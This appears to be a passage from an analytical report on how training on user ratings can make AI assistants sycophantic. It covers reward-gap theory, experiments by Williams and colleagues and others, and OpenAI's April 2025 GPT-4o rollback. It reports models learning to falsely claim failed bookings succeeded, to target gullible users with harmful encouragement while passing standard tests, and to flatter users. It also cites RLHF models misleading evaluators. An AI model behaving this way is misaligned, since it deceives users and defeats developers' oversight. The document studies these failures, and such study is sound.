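average score − (1/β) × distance from the starting model

The distance is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. The number β sets the optimization pressure. A small β keeps the assistant close to where it started, and a large β lets it move further in pursuit of high scores. For a single prompt, the ideal solution is:

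new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(βr) / Z

Z is the average of e^(βr) over the starting model's answers, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Training therefore reweights answers by the exponential of their score. Let A be 1 for an agreeing answer and 0 for a correcting one. The change in the share of agreeing answers is then:

change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / Z

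The covariance, Cov, is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. Agreement therefore rises exactly when, among the answers the starting model would give, the agreeing ones tend to have larger weights. Under weak pressure the formula simplifies to:

change in agreement ≈ β × p(1 − p) × reward gap

Here p is the starting share of agreeing answers. Since β and p(1 − p) are both positive, agreement rises if the reward gap is positive and falls if it is negative.

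An invented example shows how quickly the effect can grow. Before training, a model agrees with a false premise 20% of the time. When one answer in a pair agrees with the premise and the other doesn't, raters prefer the agreeing answer 55% of the time. All agreeing answers have the same score, as do all the others. The table also shows what happens if raters prefer the agreeing answer only 45% of the time.

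| Raters choosing the agreeing answer | Before training | β = 1 | β = 5 | β = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 20% | 23% | 41% | 65% |
| 45% | 20% | 17% | 8% | 3% |

The odds of agreement start at 20 to 80, or 0.25. Each unit of β multiplies them by 55/45, or 1.22. At β = 10 they are about 7.4 times higher, at 1.86, which means the model agrees 65% of the time. The raters' preference is equally slight in both rows, but one model agrees most of the time and the other almost never.

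The effect also depends on how often the model agreed before training. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same 55% preference would raise this to about 7% at β = 10. A model that almost always corrects the false premise produces few agreeing answers for training to reinforce, so what it learned earlier limits the effect of biased ratings.

Under strong pressure, a few extreme answers can matter more than the average. Suppose every agreeing answer scores 1, while 95% of corrections score 0 and the other 5%, which explain the mistake unusually well, score 3. Agreement then scores 0.85 higher on average. Starting again from 20% agreement, a pressure of 1 raises it to 26%, but a pressure of 2 reduces it to 8%, because each excellent correction now has about 55 times the weight of an agreeing answer. Similarly, a few very persuasive falsehoods can increase agreement even when corrections score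 higher on average. Developers who check only average scores could miss either case.

Best-of-N sampling works slightly differently because only the reward model's ranking of the answers matters, not the size of the lead. If U is the share of the model's answers that score no higher than a given answer, selection multiplies that answer's probability by N × U^(N−1). In the invented example, a lead of 0.2 would be enough for the reward model to pick an agreeing answer whenever one appeared, which would happen 89% of the time with ten attempts. In practice, the two groups' scores overlap, so the effect would usually be weaker.

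### What public reward models score higher

Shapira and colleagues then measured how often reward models favor agreement. They used factual questions from test sets such as TruthfulQA and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested an answer but said they weren't sure of it, and in others the user challenged the assistant's first answer without giving a reason. For each prompt, the researchers generated 64 answers with instructions to support the user's position and 64 with instructions to put accuracy first. When one user guessed that muscle turns into fat without exercise, an answer written to support the user said this was basically right, and an answer written to put accuracy first explained why it can't happen.

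Three public reward models, trained on human comparisons and ranging from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters, scored the answers. Agreement scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, and slightly more often when the user challenged an earlier answer. The share was similar across the models and question sets.

The gap favored correction on most prompts, but average agreement could still rise, because a low agreement rate has more room to rise than to fall. If 35% of prompts behaved like the first row of the table above and 65% like the second, average agreement would rise from 20% to about 25% at β = 10, even though the model would agree less often on most prompts. At β = 5, the average would barely change.

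The researchers also tested whether the gap predicts how selecting answers by reward changes sycophancy. They used best-of-N sampling to choose among answers from a different model that had not yet gone through preference training. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts where the gap favored agreement, and less sycophantic where it favored correction. A related model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the model they sampled from. The best-of-N result is not fully independent evidence, since the same reward model measured the gap and chose the answers. It does show that scores for answers written under instruction carry over to answers that a model gives without such instructions.

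The measured gaps may partly reflect style. A model instructed to support the user probably sounds more confident and encouraging, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Some prompts also leave nothing to correct. In one of the three examples shown, the user asks for the assistant's favorite color and suggests blue. Commercial developers often use much larger reward models trained on private data, so the 30% to 40% figure may not apply to them.

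The theorems also assume unlimited preference data, a reward model that can give any answer any score, and training that finds the exact optimum. If raters' choices don't fit the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward gap can have the opposite sign from the average log-odds. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four possible answers in which the log-odds favor agreement by 0.32 but the fitted scores favor correction by 0.07. They prove that the two signs match when the raters' bias is large compared with the error in fitting it. Other rewards used in commercial training could outweigh a positive gap. Shapira and colleagues also derive a penalty on agreement that would keep this stage of training from increasing it, one of several remedies discussed later.

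### Training directly on thumbs

Developers can also train on users' thumbs signals without first collecting comparisons. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested what this does to a model when some users reward harmful answers. They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely, and simulated the users with other language models. The experiments covered four settings:

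- **Therapy talk.** The user describes a problem such as gambling or drinking and wants approval to continue.
- **Booking assistance.** The assistant tries to book a flight or restaurant table, but the booking tool fails, and the user can't see the error.
- **Advice on actions.** The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, and may then do it.
- **Political questions.** The user's question reveals a political opinion.

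The training method, KTO, uses single answers marked good or bad, so it does not need two answers to the same prompt. In each round, the model talked to the simulated users, and a language model rated its messages from the user's point of view on a scale of 1 to 10. The researchers treated the best-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down, trained the model on both, and started the next round with the updated model. They stopped when the ratings no longer improved.

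Harmful behavior appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapy assistant encouraged gambling and theft, and the political assistant endorsed even extreme views. The booking assistant learned to claim that a failed booking had succeeded, because users rated it poorly when it admitted the error. Sometimes it talked the user out of the booking instead, asking, for example, "are you sure you want to go to New York with this weather?" Like a correction, an honest error message is true but unwelcome, and the user sees its benefit only later.

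### Learning which users reward agreement

In the first experiments, every simulated user gave ratings the model could exploit, which is unrealistic for therapy, where many people would value a difficult truth. Williams and colleagues therefore varied how many users rewarded harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% did, the model learned to give it to those users while still giving appropriate advice to almost everyone else.

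The model could do this because it saw a short profile of each user. The profiles of the 2% suggested they were gullible or too dependent on the assistant. In a test with two nearly identical profiles, one trained model gave different advice depending on those traits. The model could also learn from clues unrelated to gullibility. In a version where half the users were exploitable, the only visible difference between users was their favorite color, and the model learned to encourage those who liked red. When the profiles and opening messages were identical, the model used the conversation itself to tell users apart. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with exploitable users and 20% of conversations with other users.

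Training on only the most extreme ratings can give a small group of users a large influence. If a developer trained on the top-rated 6.25% of conversations, and the exploitable 2% of users gave the highest ratings, their conversations could make up about a third of the positive examples. Something similar could happen with real thumbs ratings if people who love an answer are more likely to rate it.

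Training on ratings is more likely to increase agreement when the raters are users rather than paid annotators. An assistant normally knows nothing about the annotator judging its answer, so it can only learn what pleases annotators on average. A user's message, history and stored profile give it information about the person rating the answer, so it can learn to adapt its answers to that person. Profiles can increase agreement even without further training. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models, placing a matching profile directly before the question increased inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points.

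Standard tests often did not detect the problem. Even when all users had given exploitable ratings, scores often stayed the same on two sycophancy tests from Sharma and colleagues' 2023 paper and a test for toxic language. When only 2% of users had, the scores matched those of the original model. The test questions included no gullible gambler asking for permission, so they were unlikely to trigger the behavior the model had learned. A test that drew users in their true proportions could also miss the problem, because a model that encouraged every exploitable user and nobody else would fail in only 2% of conversations, which a developer might mistake for noise.

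### Why filtering the ratings was not enough

Williams and colleagues tried two ways to prevent the harm while still training on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The first, mixing in existing safety data, including HH-RLHF, had little effect on harmful answers in the therapy setting, even when safety data made up 75% of the training examples. But it improved the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer might have thought the safety data was working.

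The second approach used a stronger language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove harmful conversations before training. The researchers tried a general instruction, a written list of principles and a five-point harm scale, and also tried using the rejected conversations as negative examples. Filtering often reduced harmful behavior, but no version was clearly best across the four settings. In the booking setting, filtering stopped the assistant from falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but the assistant then learned to discourage users from booking at all, which is harder to recognize as misconduct.

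For therapy and politics, the filter removed most of the harmful conversations, but the model still learned to give harmful answers from borderline ones that passed. For bookings and advice, the filter often missed subtler harm. The model's written reasoning was not a reliable warning either. When asked to reason before answering, a therapy model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being.

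These experiments show what training on user ratings can do under unfavorable conditions, but they give little evidence of how often it happens in practice. Williams and colleagues instructed the simulated users to reward harmful answers, and the booking tool failed every time. They call parts of the advice setting unrealistic because users who chose the harmful action always had a good experience with it. The simulated users also rated every conversation, and training used an eighth of them, whereas real users seldom rate an answer.

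Llama-3-8B is small by current standards, but the researchers saw similar behavior in Google's Gemma-2 models, the largest of which has 27 billion parameters. They did not train on ratings from real people, partly for ethical reasons. They cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues in which RLHF led models to mislead human evaluators about whether answers to factual and coding questions were correct.

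### How much of the agreement comes from ratings

Even if ratings can increase agreement, they may not be its main source in ordinary models. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) measured sycophancy at successive stages of training in three families of open models. Developers first train a model to predict text, then train it on example answers (supervised fine-tuning), and then on preferences. The table shows sycophancy scores in percent just before and just after preference training.

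| What the test counts | SmolLM3 3B | OLMo 3 7B | Tülu 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giving up a correct answer when the user disputes it | 53.4 → 48.0 | 60.5 → 63.8 | 50.9 → 45.1 |
| Siding with the user's stated opinion | 91.8 → 91.8 | 79.6 → 81.8 | 84.8 → 92.0 |
| Protecting the user's self-image when giving advice | 76.6 → 74.2 | 83.9 → 87.9 | 74.5 → 73.7 |

Preference training increased the score in four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points in those four, but the average change across all nine was only about +0.3 points. One of the largest later increases came from training that didn't use ratings. OLMo 3's score on the opinion test rose by 11.7 points when its developers trained it on tasks that a program could check.

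These results are compatible with Shapira and colleagues' theory that preference training can increase or decrease agreement, but Yang and colleagues did not measure reward gaps, so they can't confirm it. They did find some bias toward sycophancy in the preference data. They identified a pattern in each model's internal activity that made its answers more sycophantic when strengthened, and in all three model families the chosen answers matched this pattern more closely than the rejected ones did. But the models saw 7 to 43 times as many examples in supervised fine-tuning as in preference training, and the four datasets that matched the pattern best all came from supervised fine-tuning.

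Human ratings may still have influenced the models indirectly. Much of the fine-tuning data came from leading commercial models, which had already gone through preference training. If ratings made those models more agreeable, fine-tuning on their answers could have made the new models more agreeable too. Yang and colleagues scored one set of human preference data and found that it matched the sycophancy pattern less than their models' own training data did, but they had no access to the commercial models' training data. Their models are also small, and their preference training used methods such as DPO rather than a reward model.

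The stage of training at which agreement arises also depends on the kind of agreement. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 versions of five open models on multiple-choice questions. Models that had only learned to predict text already shifted towards an answer suggested in the prompt, and a suggestion from a professor moved them more than one from an unreliable source. These models mostly kept their answers when the user objected to an answer without giving a reason or an alternative. Every version with further training gave in to these objections more often than the model it came from, even on questions where the two had been equally sure.

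This seems to contradict Yang and colleagues, who found that models often abandoned correct answers before any fine-tuning. In Yang's experiments, the starting model for Tülu 3, which both groups tested, did so 59% of the time. But Yang's simulated users pressed harder, with arguments and citations, and another language model judged the free-form replies. Yao and colleagues only had the user object, without giving reasons, and measured the model's answer probabilities directly. They also note that further training makes models more confident, so a model may change its answer less often even if the user's claim influences it just as much.

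Replacing human raters with a language model does not necessarily remove the pressure to agree. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on scores from an automated judge whose rubrics emphasized values such as empathy and supportiveness. After 1,000 training steps, it agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that played those values down. The researchers had picked values likely to favor sycophancy, and rubrics built on randomly chosen values increased agreement in some cases and reduced it in others.

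Yang and colleagues could compare the training stages only because the developers had published the versions of their models saved after each one. Most developers don't publish these versions, so outsiders usually can't tell whether ratings made a commercial assistant more agreeable unless its developer explains what changed.

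## The April 2025 GPT-4o update and its rollback

In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, posted on April 29, the company blamed the update's sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback. On May 2, it published a longer account of how it had trained, tested and launched the update. These two posts are the main public evidence that user ratings can make a commercial assistant more sycophantic.

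The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished on Friday, April 25. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness since May 2024. OpenAI expected this update to be subtle, so it didn't announce the change. Staff watched usage and user feedback over the weekend, and by Sunday they saw that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday, April 28, they began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

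By then users had spent days posting screenshots. One had told ChatGPT that they had stopped taking their medication and begun a spiritual awakening. According to CNN (2025), it replied, "I am so proud of you. And — I honor your journey." Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled* that OpenAI declined to comment on this case when the BBC asked. Another user claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster, in a parody of the trolley problem. ChatGPT told them that this was not wrong, "just revealing". Willison (2025) highlighted a Reddit post in which a user said ChatGPT had called a plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and advised putting $30,000 into it.

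People share the most absurd answers, so these examples don't show how often the model behaved this way. Two of them are jokes that wouldn't have misled anyone. The medication answer comes closest to a case where the model should have corrected the user and didn't. A user pleased with their decision to stop the drug might well have given the answer a thumbs-up, and any harm would have come later.

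After the rollback, CNN's Anna Stewart tested ChatGPT by asking whether it thought she was a god. It said she might be one in a metaphorical sense, but that there is no evidence that any human is literally a deity. Grok, xAI's chatbot, replied "Nah, you're not a god". Both replies are corrections, although ChatGPT's is gentler.

### How thumbs entered the training

The update combined several changes that OpenAI had first tested separately, including fresher data and better use of user feedback and memory (details that ChatGPT keeps from a user's earlier chats). One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI doesn't explain what the primary signal measures.

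An invented example shows how a second signal can do this. Suppose that, for a mistaken user, the primary signal scores an agreeing answer 0.3 below a correction, and the thumbs signal scores it 0.2 above. If thumbs carry a share w of the total weight, the combined reward gap is:

gap = 0.2w − 0.3(1 − w) = 0.5w − 0.3

The gap is zero when w is 0.6, so the reward favors agreement once thumbs ratings have more than 60% of the weight. The last column of the table shows the result of applying the training formula from the previous section to a model that initially agrees 20% of the time, with an optimization pressure of 10.

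| Weight on thumbs | Combined reward gap | Agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −0.30 | 1% |
| 20% | −0.20 | 3% |
| 40% | −0.10 | 8% |
| 60% | 0 | 20% |
| 80% | +0.10 | 40% |

The thumbs signal affects the model's behavior well before it makes up 60% of the reward. At a weight of 40%, the reward still favors corrections, but the trained model agrees with 8% of mistaken users instead of 1%. Users comparing the new version with the old one would notice the difference. OpenAI said only that the primary signal lost influence, so its account fits a thumbs weight of 40% as well as one above 60%.

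The combined reward favors agreement over correction when the thumbs signal's share of the total weight exceeds a threshold. That threshold is the primary signal's lead for corrections divided by the sum of that lead and the thumbs signal's lead for agreement. If thumbs favored agreement by 0.9 instead of 0.2, the threshold would be 25%. OpenAI published neither the weights nor the scores, so outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold the April update was on.

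Several changes together can also reverse the gap when none would alone. Suppose each of three changes raises the gap by 0.12, starting from −0.3. Any one of them leaves the gap at −0.18, but all three bring it to +0.06. A developer who tested the changes one at a time would find corrections ahead every time. This would fit OpenAI's early assessment that each change had looked beneficial individually but that the combination may have made the model more sycophantic.

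It is unclear how new this use of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings was. Willison was surprised that OpenAI seemed to be using the clicks in this way for the first time, after collecting them for a couple of years. But in its April 29 post, OpenAI describes them as one of the signals it ordinarily uses to teach models its principles. Both could be true if OpenAI had used the clicks less directly for earlier models, for instance to choose training examples, but it doesn't explain.

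### Users' approval as a launch test

Ratings entered a second time when OpenAI decided whether to release the update. A candidate model goes through several checks:

- **Offline evaluations** run the model on fixed sets of prompts that cover subjects such as math, coding, chat and personality.
- **Spot checks**, which staff call "vibe checks", are long conversations between the model and in-house experts.
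- **Safety evaluations** can block a launch. In April 2025 they focused mostly on harm that a malicious user might cause.
- **A/B tests** come last and give the model to a small number of users.

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI's research on related problems, including emotional reliance on the assistant, wasn't yet part of the release process. The offline evaluations generally looked good and users in the A/B test seemed to like the model, but some expert testers said its behavior felt slightly off. OpenAI launched the model anyway because of the positive signals from users, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

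Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a reprint of a New York Times investigation, reports that engineers built many versions of the update and kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety tests. In the A/B tests, users preferred the responses of one version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

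The accounts differ on how clearly staff saw the problem. OpenAI writes that its hands-on testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy, though some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The Decoder, summarizing the Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found HH too sycophantic and warned against releasing it. OpenAI's version would mean the company lacked a test that could confirm its testers' vague unease, while the Times's would mean it gave usage figures more weight than a problem staff had already identified.

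Under either account, the A/B test was a poor check on the training. A model trained partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings should do well on a test that counts them, so the test was unlikely to expose a fault the ratings had caused. Choosing users' favorite among several versions also adds further optimization pressure. It works like best-of-N sampling, except that the developer picks among whole models and user approval replaces the reward model's score.

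An A/B test also measures overall results, which can hide the source of an improvement. Suppose users are mistaken in 5% of the conversations they rate, and agreeing with them raises the thumbs-up share in those conversations from 70% to 80%. The overall share rises by half a percentage point, which the developer can't distinguish from a half-point gain due to better answers.

The journalist Kelsey Piper proposed one explanation for why so many people complained within days about a model that test users had liked. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT’s ‘annoying’ new personality* (Nolan, 2025) reports that she compared the update to New Coke, the 1985 recipe that won taste tests and then annoyed customers. Users may prefer a flattering answer in a side-by-side comparison but tire of constant flattery.

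This would explain a good result in side-by-side comparisons. It explains the return visits less well, because people in an A/B test use the new version for as long as the test runs. Perhaps the test ended before users tired of the flattery, or perhaps most users never minded it and the complaints came from a minority. OpenAI has not published ratings from the days after the launch. It says the model failed to meet the company's expectations, which could be true even if the thumbs ratings were still favorable.

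Public complaints also provided information that ratings didn't. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee quoted by Futurism, thought the company hadn't known the extent of the problem until people complained on Reddit and Twitter. Screenshots of ChatGPT praising other people's terrible ideas can expose flattery that is hard to spot in a single chat. María Victoria Carro, who studies sycophancy at the University of Buenos Aires, told CNN that flattery reduces trust when it is too obvious.

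### How far the case supports the theory

The evidence that ratings influenced the launch decision is fairly strong. OpenAI is describing its own choice and has little reason to invent an embarrassing one, and the Times's sources agree that users preferred the version that was released.

The evidence that thumbs ratings caused the sycophancy is weaker. OpenAI published what it calls an early assessment a week after the launch, and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift. It has not published an ablation, which would test the effect directly by training the same model again without the thumbs signal and comparing the two. OpenAI also suspects that memory contributed in some cases, but says it has no evidence that memory increases sycophancy broadly.

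Training may not have been the only cause. VentureBeat (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the company had launched the model with a system message that had unintended effects. OpenAI says that rewriting the system prompt on Sunday night, without retraining the model, quickly reduced much of the harm. This doesn't prove that the original prompt was at fault, because a new prompt can suppress behavior learned in training. But the improvement is a reason to doubt that ratings caused the whole episode.

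The problem also seems to have started before April 25. In the post VentureBeat quotes, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman complained about "the last couple of GPT-4o updates". The rollback may therefore have returned users to a model that was already more sycophantic than its predecessors.

OpenAI describes the updated model's sycophancy as flattering users, validating their doubts, fueling anger, encouraging impulsive actions and reinforcing negative emotions. The largest gap for this report is that OpenAI gives no figures on whether the model corrected fewer factual mistakes. The episode therefore supports the claim that ratings can reward validation, but it is little evidence on whether thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings penalized factual corrections.

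### What OpenAI promised and what it has published

On April 29 OpenAI said it would revise how it collects and uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It also promised to let more users test models before release and to offer a choice of default personalities. On May 2 it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process and committed to blocking launches over problems such as deception or a flawed personality, even when the A/B results look good and the evidence against the model is only qualitative.

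OpenAI's *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), a statement from August 4, is the main public follow-up on long-term satisfaction. It says the company has changed how it uses feedback and is improving how it measures long-term usefulness, but it describes no method and gives no results. OpenAI says it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether users did what they came to do. It also tracks whether people return daily, weekly or monthly. According to the Times, HH had done better on return visits. Return visits come later than a thumbs-up, but a user who never discovers a mistake has no reason to stay away.

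In the same statement, OpenAI said it would change how ChatGPT handles questions such as "Should I break up with my boyfriend?" so that it helps users weigh the decision and leaves the answer to them. With the user who plans to skip a sister's wedding, ChatGPT would ask questions that might lead the user to reconsider, without approving the plan or calling it wrong.

Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5 and published its first sycophancy figures for a new model. The company had graded responses for sycophancy and used the score as a reward in training, according to its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a report on the model's safety tests. OpenAI then compared the new models with the most recent GPT-4o.

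| Model | Sycophancy score on fixed prompts (lower is better) | Change in real conversations, against GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.145 | (baseline) |
| GPT-5, fast version | 0.052 | −69% for free users, −75% for paying users |
| GPT-5, reasoning version | 0.040 | Not reported |

This is a large improvement, and the figures from real conversations suggest that it isn't confined to test prompts. But OpenAI calls those figures preliminary, and it doesn't explain what a score of 0.145 means or how its grader treats a mistaken user. OpenAI also trained the model to lower a sycophancy score, so a test with a similar grader would miss any agreement that the grader overlooks. The baseline is not the withdrawn April update, so the table doesn't show how bad that version was.

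Another result in the card is more closely related to factual correction. OpenAI tested GPT-5's reasoning version on AbstentionBench, a set of questions that a model should decline to answer as written because they are ill-posed, lack information or have no answer. It recognized 53% of them, compared with 44% for its predecessor, o3. The test covers more than false premises, so this isn't a correction rate, but it suggests that the model often answered questions it should have challenged.

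OpenAI also continued to use user preferences in GPT-5. ChatGPT used a router to send each message to the faster or the slower model, and OpenAI trained the router continuously on signals that included how often users preferred a response, when they switched models, and measured correctness.

Later system cards focus on a related problem, emotional reliance. In an October 2025 addendum to the GPT-5 card, OpenAI introduced a test for it and reported that responses falling short of the company's standards in sensitive conversations had dropped by 65% to 80%. The safety section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), published in May, has tests for mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, but no sycophancy score. The table of contents of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the card for the default ChatGPT models released in August, lists no sycophancy test either. OpenAI may still run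 such tests without publishing them.

The emotional reliance test simulates long conversations with a difficult user and measures the share of the assistant's messages that comply with OpenAI's policy. The two August models scored 0.961 and 0.965, compared with 0.989 for the version they replaced, and OpenAI did not find the drop statistically significant for the stronger model. The test does not measure whether an assistant corrects factual errors, such as the wrong launch date in the literature review.

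Both 2026 cards include a factual test based on conversations that users had flagged for errors. The stronger August model, GPT-5.6 Sol, made roughly 60% fewer errors on it than GPT-5.5 Instant. The test is useful for learning from complaints, but it tends to leave out errors that match users' own mistaken beliefs, because users don't notice them.

The August release also shows how OpenAI now handles conflicting test results. Sol scored significantly worse than its predecessor on simulated conversations about self-harm (0.901 against 0.967). OpenAI found no increase in undesirable responses when it tried the model on real users, and it released the model while promising to investigate the discrepancy. As in April 2025, the company gave more weight to evidence from live use than to a warning. This time, however, it checked the live data for bad responses, which is a better safeguard than asking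 whether users liked them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the closest published counterpart to the promise to block launches over behavior. It describes alignment evaluations that could block even internal use of the model, which OpenAI released in September. Its summary of the alignment results emphasizes whether Astra respects security boundaries and stays within its authorized scope. Those concerns are urgent for a model that can carry out cyberattacks, but they are different from whether a model flatters users or fails to correct them.

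### The users who wanted GPT-4o back

In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as the default in ChatGPT. Many users were angry and organized online under the hashtag #Keep4o. According to VentureBeat, they valued the old model's conversational tone, emotional responsiveness and consistency. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that OpenAI restored subscribers' access to GPT-4o within 24 hours, after requests from paying customers.

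The model they wanted back scored almost three times as high as its replacement on OpenAI's own test of sycophancy. But users may have wanted it back for other reasons, since the two models differed in many other ways and users had built habits around the old one. OpenAI (2026) says that some subscribers needed more time to move tasks such as creative ideation. A novelist who liked GPT-4o's style may have had no opinion on how it handled mistakes. The users were also defending a different version of GPT-4o from the one OpenAI had withdrawn in April.

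The reaction is better evidence that some users strongly prefer warmth, which is possible without agreement. OpenAI responded to that preference with GPT-5.1 in November. Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025) reports that Fidji Simo, who runs OpenAI's consumer products, wrote at the launch that the company had to be vigilant about people becoming attached to its models. Within eight months, OpenAI had changed ChatGPT in response to complaints that it was too flattering and complaints that it was not warm enough. Both sets of complaints came from people who felt strongly enough to speak up, and they may be no more typical of users than the people who click thumbs.

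In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), Reddit users planned protests for February outside the company's San Francisco headquarters and in other cities. The #keep4o movement called the decision a "calculated breach of trust" in its *#keep4o COMMUNITY PRESS RELEASE* (2026), and accused OpenAI of breaking promises about how long the model would stay and of giving too little notice. These complaints have nothing to do with whether the model agreed with users.

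TechRadar quotes OpenAI's justification that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. By the company's count of more than 800 million users in November, that could be as many as 800,000 people. The share understates demand because free users could not select the model and subscribers had to pick it over a newer default. OpenAI did not publish the share among users who could choose GPT-4o, or whether those who stayed with it rated its corrections differently.

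## Ways to collect and use ratings that penalize correction less

A developer who wants ratings to penalize corrections less can change when people rate, who rates, which questions are on the form, or how training uses the scores. Most evidence on these changes comes from experiments and calculations, and only a little comes from assistants in everyday use.

### Asking again later

The most direct remedy is to ask users a second question after they have acted. The user with the Tesla paragraph might get it a week later, after a colleague has read the review. Sharma, McCain and colleagues similarly suggest at the end of their study of Claude that assistants check in with users periodically, as people do in their relationships, and that developers train on long-term outcomes instead of momentary satisfaction. Both are ideas for future work.

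Some users change their minds about sycophantic responses. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), an analysis of online discussions about ChatGPT, quotes one user as saying, "I was deeply convinced that my project would be successful thanks to ChatGPT's sycophancy." A later rating would have captured this user's disappointment, which a thumbs-up during the project would have missed. But later ratings would not all go against agreement. Users raised serious concerns about sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions and were positive about it in about 10%, some because they felt that validation had helped their mental health.

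The harder problem is that a developer would get few second ratings. Suppose an assistant answers a million messages, users rate 0.6% of the answers, and 5% of those ratings come from users who were mistaken. That gives 300 immediate ratings from mistaken users. If 39% of these users answered a follow-up question, as the paid participants in the browser study did, the developer would have 117 second ratings. If one ordinary user in twenty answered, there would be 15.

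About a hundred second ratings are enough for an audit. With a typical spread of ratings on a five-point scale, they could reveal a gap of about half a point between agreeing answers and corrections. They are too few to teach a reward model which corrections are good, since corrections differ in subject, tone and length. The developer could give each second rating more weight, but with 15 of them against 300 immediate ratings, each would need to count about eight times as much to reach the 28% threshold in the earlier example. Fifteen people would then strongly influence how the model treats everyone who is mistaken. Second ratings therefore look more useful for checking a model than for training one.

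The users who answer may also be unrepresentative, because those who left after a bad outcome or an annoying correction never see the question. Records that cover everybody can avoid part of this problem. *Directional AI Advice* (2026), an experiment in outpatient care, gave some patients access to a chatbot and then examined their clinic visits three to six months later. It first confirmed that patients with and without the chatbot came back equally often, since otherwise a difference in later tests or prescriptions might only have reflected who returned. An effect on medical testing remained months later, although the link to the chatbot had expired right after the first visit. Such records can show that advice changed what people did, but somebody still has to judge whether the change was good for them.

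A developer could check whether users who received a correction return less often than users who received agreement. If they do, later ratings will overstate how well users responded to the correction, because the ratings come only from those who stayed.

Delaying the rating helps good corrections least, because the mistake they prevent never happens. For factual questions, the follow-up can ask whether the user has since confirmed the answer. The Tesla user who looked up the launch date knows that the assistant was right, even though no colleague ever complained. The wedding example has no similar check. Hindsight simulation, which Liang and colleagues tested in imaginary shops, avoids the wait.

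### Measuring over weeks

Developers can also replace ratings of single answers with longer-term measures, such as how satisfied users are after a month or whether they return. This helps if users gradually learn which assistant serves them better, but there was little sign of this in the longest controlled comparison covered here between assistants that agree with users more and those that agree less.

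*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 people in the United States. A control group had no assistant. The other participants each had twelve conversations with a version of GPT-4o that agreed with them, stayed neutral, or questioned their views. The researchers chose topics in which the person was considering, or had taken, a possibly unwise action, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. Many participants were therefore in the position of the user who wants to skip a sister's wedding.

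Participants rated the agreeing assistant more helpful than the other two throughout the three weeks. They felt better after talking to it and were more inclined to act on its advice. They also felt better understood by it, and this feeling grew over time, although the assistant remembered nothing between conversations. Twelve ratings over three weeks favored agreement, as a single rating did in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues. The result is also evidence against the idea that people soon tire of flattery, at least when its tone is no more effusive than that of the alternatives, since the researchers gave all three versions the same style instructions.

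People who had used the agreeing assistant were less satisfied with their real-world social interactions than those who had used the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). They spent as much time with other people as before, and their emotional well-being did not differ. The effect is small, and the researchers had registered this measure as exploratory. But it shows why waiting longer to ask for ratings is not enough by itself. A developer who asked users after three weeks only how they liked the assistant would have found a clear preference for the agreeing one and missed their lower satisfaction with their social interactions.

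Retention, the share of users who come back, has the same weakness. Cheng and colleagues found in experiments that people said they were more willing to return to the agreeing assistant, and they conclude that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy because it encourages people to adopt and keep using a product.

Stated intentions may not match behavior, and the three-week trial can't settle whether they do. About 16% of participants with an assistant did not finish all twelve sessions, and the share did not differ significantly between the three versions. But participants earned a bonus for finishing, and people free to choose their chatbot might have given up the challenging one in the first week.

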